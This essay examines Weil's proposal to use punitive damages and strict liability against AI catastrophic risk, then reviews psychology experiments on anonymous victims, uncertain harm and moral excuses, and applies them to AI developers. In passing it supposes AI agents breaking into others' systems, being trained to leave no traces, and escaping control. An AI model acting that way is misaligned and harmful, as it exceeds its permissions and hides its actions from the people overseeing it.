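In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. A company that expects to pay only for small accidents has no financial reason to worry about the large ones. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages that make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a harm that its developer can pay for, the court would add a sum for the much worse harm that the developer risked at the same time.

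As a rough illustration, suppose a new model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that its developer can pay for, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that would kill a million people. The disaster risk amounts to ten expected deaths, or $100 million at $10 million a life, a round figure close to the one American regulators use. Only one such model in ten will lead to a court case, so the court has to charge ten times as much, adding $1 billion to the bill for the accident. A large company could pay that, but would much rather spend part of it on safety beforehand.

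Weil would combine these damages with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. The programme for his February 2026 talk, Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), adds compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. Developers would have to pay for this insurance before any harm occurred.

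The proposal doesn't depend on anyone surviving to sue, and it gives no weight to the claim that a rival would have done the same, because it charges each developer for the risk from its own system. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and the forecasters' estimates of extinction differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Large risks would also produce damages too large to collect. If the model had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the same calculation would give $8 quadrillion, more than sixty years of the world's output. No company could pay that and no insurer would cover it, so compulsory insurance would amount to a ban.

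Punitive damages also depend on a smaller accident happening first, and developers could respond by preventing such accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, a company might train its agents never to leave traces in other people's systems, which would cut its legal bills but leave everyone worse informed. Weil concedes that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate such warning shots. He would therefore allow the extra damages only as far as the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also tend to reduce the large one. This limit is sensible, but judges would have to decide which safety measures would work against a catastrophe that nobody has seen.

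Others would give the courts a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that liability should mostly fill gaps until legislatures pass proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the core problem, that developers impose risks on people outside the company. A regulator can act before the first accident, and it can demand a test without putting a price on extinction. But someone has to write the regulator's rules first, whereas a court can start with existing law. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his own article, American law currently requires a claimant to prove negligence, so even his proposal would need judges or legislators to change the law.

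## Experiments on anonymous victims and uncertain harm

Sykes and Matza thought that an absent or unknown victim makes a norm easier to forget, but they didn't test the idea. Psychologists and economists have since run many experiments on anonymous victims and uncertain harm. They have found fairly good evidence that people use uncertainty as an excuse, but the evidence that anonymity matters is weaker than its reputation suggests.

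In many of these experiments, participants are asked to help a stranger, and in others they judge someone who has misbehaved. Relatively few let participants profit at a stranger's expense, which is what Sykes and Matza's car thieves did and what critics accuse AI developers of doing. Effects on helping may not carry over to harming, since someone who ignores a charity's statistics about hungry children may still never steal from a child.

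### Helping a stranger

People sent more than $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, a baby stuck in a well in Texas. The same money, spent on preventive health care, might have saved hundreds of children. Psychologists call this tendency to do more for a particular victim than for statistical ones the identifiable victim effect. It is hard to test, because donors also learn something about the victim from a name or a photograph, and they may be responding to that information.

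In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) gave 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University $10 each in tokens. Half the students then drew a card that made them lose the money. Each of the others could share with one of the losers, whose identity they would never learn. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and the rest drew it afterwards. Those who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12.

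Small and Loewenstein then asked 234 people in Pittsburgh to donate some of the $5 they had just earned for filling in a survey. The money would help build a house for a poor family. People gave $2.93 on average when the letter said the charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 when it said the charity had yet to choose. About 70% gave something in the first case and 57% in the second. But the samples were small, and the second result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

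In the best-known experiment, from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave about twice as much as people who read statistics about hunger in Africa. Maier, Wong and Feldman later repeated the work with about 1,000 participants and found no effect. They estimated that identifying the victim explained 0% of the variation in donations, with a plausible range up to 0.3%.

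The wider literature gives little more support. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping, which explains about a quarter of one percent of the variation. The effect appeared mainly with a single victim, or in special circumstances such as an appeal with a photograph of a poor child. When Maier and his colleagues reanalysed the same results and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the correlation fell to 0.002. Other researchers then repeated a classic experiment about sick children, asking 1,835 Americans how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. Naming and picturing the children made no difference to the amount.

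None of these replications tested exactly what Small and Loewenstein varied, whether the recipient had already been chosen. The original results may still be right, but they look more doubtful now than they did in 2003.

People may also care more about extinction than about scattered deaths. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) found the best support for the explanation that people respond to the proportion of a group that dies. A disease that kills all 100 people in a village seems worse to them than one that kills 100 people across a country. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would wipe out the largest group there is, so if this explanation is right, it should move people more than the imaginary pill that kills 100 people in a city of a million. However, *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 participants, found that people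 tend to help less as the number of victims grows.

### Judging the person who did it

*Nameless + harmless = blameless* (Gino, Shu and Bazerman, 2010), which seems directly relevant to the argument about AI, reported five laboratory studies in which people judged somebody else's unethical behaviour. They condemned the behaviour more, and wanted to punish it more, when they could identify the victim and when it turned out badly. According to the paper, neither fact should change how unethical the behaviour was.

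*Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025) repeated a study in which chance decided whether a behaviour caused harm. In the original, people judged the behaviour by its outcome, especially when they could identify the victim. The replication's main test, specified in advance, did not confirm this. Max Bazerman, who took part in both studies, wrote of the 2010 paper, "I have lost faith in the paper's claims". His statement appeared on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Francesca Gino's joint papers. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all five of the paper's studies and that he had never had the raw data.

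In 2023, Data Colada's *Clusterfake* opened a series of blog posts alleging fraud in four of Gino's other papers. The series did not cover the 2010 paper, and Gino denies fabricating data. Even so, nobody should now rely on it as evidence that anonymity makes wrongdoing look better. *No harm, no foul*, by Gino, Moore and Bazerman, reported six more studies in which people condemned the same act more when it happened to end badly, but it would be unwise to rely on those without an independent replication either.

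Independent evidence suggests that outcomes affect judgments. In 1988 Baron and Hershey found that people rated a medical decision as worse when the patient died, even though the doctor had known the same facts in both cases, and a much larger replication found the same thing. So people probably go easier on a drunk driver who hits nobody. But they sometimes blame people for acts that do no damage. *Benefiting from misfortune* concerns acts that people blame even though they cause no harm and aren't meant to. Its example is the trader Greg Lippmann, who made money by betting against the American housing market.

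Ziano et al. (2021) repeated an earlier study and again found that people think indirect harm less wrong than direct harm, though the difference was smaller than in the original. In their example, Ann can hurt Bob directly by pushing him off a swing, or indirectly by sawing through the branch that holds it. A developer whose machine kills people is more like Ann sawing the branch. Small and Loewenstein found in *The Devil You Know* that people punish an identified wrongdoer more harshly than an equivalent unidentified one, so the public may be less angry with all the developers if nobody can tell which of them built the machine.

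### Taking money from someone you can't see

Experiments on harming people come closest to what Sykes and Matza had in mind. *The Effects of Victim Anonymity on Unethical Behavior* (2016) describes three. Participants withheld more life-saving products from anonymous victims than from identifiable ones, shared money less fairly with an anonymous partner, and cheated an anonymous person more. In each experiment, the guilt people expected to feel accounted for the difference. This fits Sykes and Matza's idea well, since people who expect no guilt have less reason to hold back.

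In another set of experiments, advisers with a conflict of interest likewise gave more biased advice to several people, or to one unidentified person, than to one identified person.

In two of the three studies in *Careful Cheating* (Amir, Kogut and Bereby-Meyer, 2016), people cheated a group more than an individual. But the experimenters had stated the harm only as a total for the group, so participants could tell themselves that each member would lose very little. In the other study, the experimenters stated what each person would lose, and participants did not cheat groups more than individuals. They cheated more when that loss was small, whether one person or many bore it.

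These results suggest that the excuse "it hardly hurts anyone", a denial of injury, has more effect than the anonymity of the group does by itself. This matters for AI because the same risk can seem large or small depending on how it is described. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone adds very little to the danger any one person faces over a lifetime, but it also means 800,000 expected deaths. If people who stand to gain respond to the individual figure, a developer might feel more comfortable after hearing the risk described that way.

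I see little reason for confidence in any of these studies on harming, because they are few and nobody seems to have repeated them on a large scale.

When other researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018, they succeeded for about half of the papers.

### Uncertainty as an excuse

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, had students choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger or $5 each. About three-quarters chose the even split. In another version, students could see their own payment but not the stranger's. The $6 option was equally likely to be good or bad for the stranger, and students could find out which with one free click. Nearly half didn't click. When the $6 option was bad for the stranger, fewer than 40% chose the even split.

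Only about 40 people or fewer made choices in each version, but later research supports the finding. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 22 papers with more than 6,500 participants and found that 40% avoided learning how their choices affected others. Generous choices were also about 16 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information.

*Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley 2016) tested whether people use risk as an excuse not to give, as distinct from simply disliking risk. Participants chose between certain sums and lotteries that paid out either to themselves or to the American Red Cross. When they didn't have to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, they treated risk to the charity's money much as they treated risk to their own. When they could keep money that might otherwise go to the charity, they were more put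 off by the chance that the charity would get nothing. They also became more willing to accept risk in their own payments when the alternative was to give money to the charity.

If people simply disliked risky donations, they would have disliked them in both situations, so at least part of their caution was an excuse. Someone who asks for proof of AI's dangers but accepts its benefits on trust applies the same double standard.

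Uncertainty sometimes makes people less selfish. Kappes and colleagues (2018) distinguished uncertainty about whether a choice will lead to a bad outcome from uncertainty about how badly that outcome would affect someone. A man with a cough may not know whether he will infect the woman next to him on the bus, or he may not know whether the infection would give her a sniffle or put her in hospital. *A dual-process approach to prosocial behavior under COVID-19 uncertainty* summarizes their seven studies, in which the first kind of uncertainty made people less considerate, as in earlier research, but the second made them more so, both in games for real money and in hypothetical decisions about infectious disease.

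Doubts about AI extinction are mostly of the first kind. People are unsure whether a machine will escape control and kill everyone, but they know how being killed would affect the victims. Kappes and colleagues' result is more encouraging for lesser disasters. An engineer who expects an agent to break into other people's systems, but doesn't know whether it will reach a statistics portal or a hospital, may be more careful because of that doubt.

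With AI, the probability of harm is also unknown. Vives and FeldmanHall (2018), in *Tolerance to ambiguous uncertainty predicts prosocial behavior*, found that people who were comfortable with unknown odds cooperated and trusted more in games, while comfort with known odds predicted neither. The link disappeared once players had learned enough about what the others would do. Perhaps developers who can tolerate not knowing whether their rivals will keep to a pause would be more willing to agree to one. But Vives and FeldmanHall compared people's temperaments and didn't test whether unknown odds give anyone an excuse.

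### Whether the excuse comes first

Sykes and Matza claimed that the excuse comes before the act and makes it possible. Maruna and Copes (2005) reviewed the evidence in *What Have We Learned from Five Decades of Neutralization Research?* Many studies had surveyed people once and found that those who accepted more excuses had committed more offences. Such surveys can't show which came first, because a boy who has stolen a car may then start to believe that car theft is harmless. Maruna and Copes concluded that the theory poorly explains why people first offend but may better explain why they carry on or stop. An excuse invented after the first theft could still make the second one easier.

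*The Techniques of Neutralization and Violence* (Agnew, 1994) used a national survey that questioned the same American adolescents repeatedly. Those who accepted justifications for violence were more likely to be violent later, particularly if they disapproved of violence in general. Neutralization theory predicts this difference, because people who approve of violence don't need to justify it. But a survey can't rule out that something else, such as a violent home, led adolescents both to accept the justifications and to be violent.

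Experiments can rule this out, because the experimenter decides who gets the excuse. Dana and colleagues' hidden payments and Exley's risky donations are both evidence that an excuse available beforehand changes what people do. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* adds to this evidence with a game in which pairs of players could lie about their rolls. Without a charity in the game, the pairs did not report significantly more doubles than chance would produce. They were more dishonest when lying also benefited a charity at no cost to them. Their excuse was closer to "I didn't do it for myself" than to "nobody got hurt". The participants were mainly biology and psychology students playing for small sums.

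Piquero, Tibbetts and Blankenship (2005) asked 133 MBA students whether they would keep promoting a hypothetical drug that regulators were about to recall because it was dangerous. Students who agreed with common business justifications, such as the idea that the government exaggerates the dangers of most products, were generally more willing to sell it. That idea denies injury to victims nobody could name, so the study is unusually close to the case of AI. However, the students only reported on a questionnaire what they would do, and some may have agreed with the justifications because they already wanted to sell the drug.

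### What carries over to AI developers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI developers use the uncertainty of harm or the anonymity of victims to excuse catastrophic risk. In the large surveys, AI researchers estimate how likely disaster is, and Ozer and Nti studied the excuses that AI models produce, not those of developers. In the nearest work, *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer. This resembles denial of responsibility, although an engineer who writes one component may be right that he can't control what others build with it.

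The results on avoiding information probably carry over best. A developer decides which tests to run, how long to run them and whether to let outsiders look, so it can often choose not to find out, much like the student who doesn't click the button. But a real test takes money and time, so a company may skip one for reasons other than not wanting to know. Exley's result also seems likely to carry over, since AI catastrophe is uncertain and developers have far more to gain than a student does.

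The case that anonymity matters is much weaker. Most of the evidence comes from donations, where the effect has nearly vanished, and the victims of an extinction would include the developers' own families, whom they can easily picture. Unlike participants who make one choice in ten minutes, developers argue about these risks for years, with colleagues and in public, which may weaken their excuses or give them time to build better ones.

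A good test would use Exley's method on people who make real decisions about AI models. Researchers would show several hundred developers the same anonymous safety report, including its uncertainties, and ask whether the model it describes should be released. They would tell half the developers that a "no" would delay one of their own company's products by three months, and the other half that it would delay none of them. Since everyone reads the same report, any difference between the groups would have to come from the delay to their own product. If 50% of the developers with no product at stake called the risk too speculative to justify a delay, and 70% of the others did, about 90 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a ten-point difference would take nearly 400 in each.

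Beforehand, the researchers would ask each developer whether it is wrong to endanger the public and what evidence would justify a delay. The first answer would separate people who accept the norm from those who reject it, and the second would show who demanded stronger evidence after reading the report. To learn whether the excuse comes before or after the act, the researchers would have to follow the same people through several real releases and record their reasons before and after each one.

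Companies would have to agree to the experiment, and their staff would know they were being watched, which tends to improve behaviour. The delay would also have to be real, or developers would see through it. The experiment would measure an average difference between two groups, so it couldn't show whether Jensen Huang or any other particular executive has private doubts.
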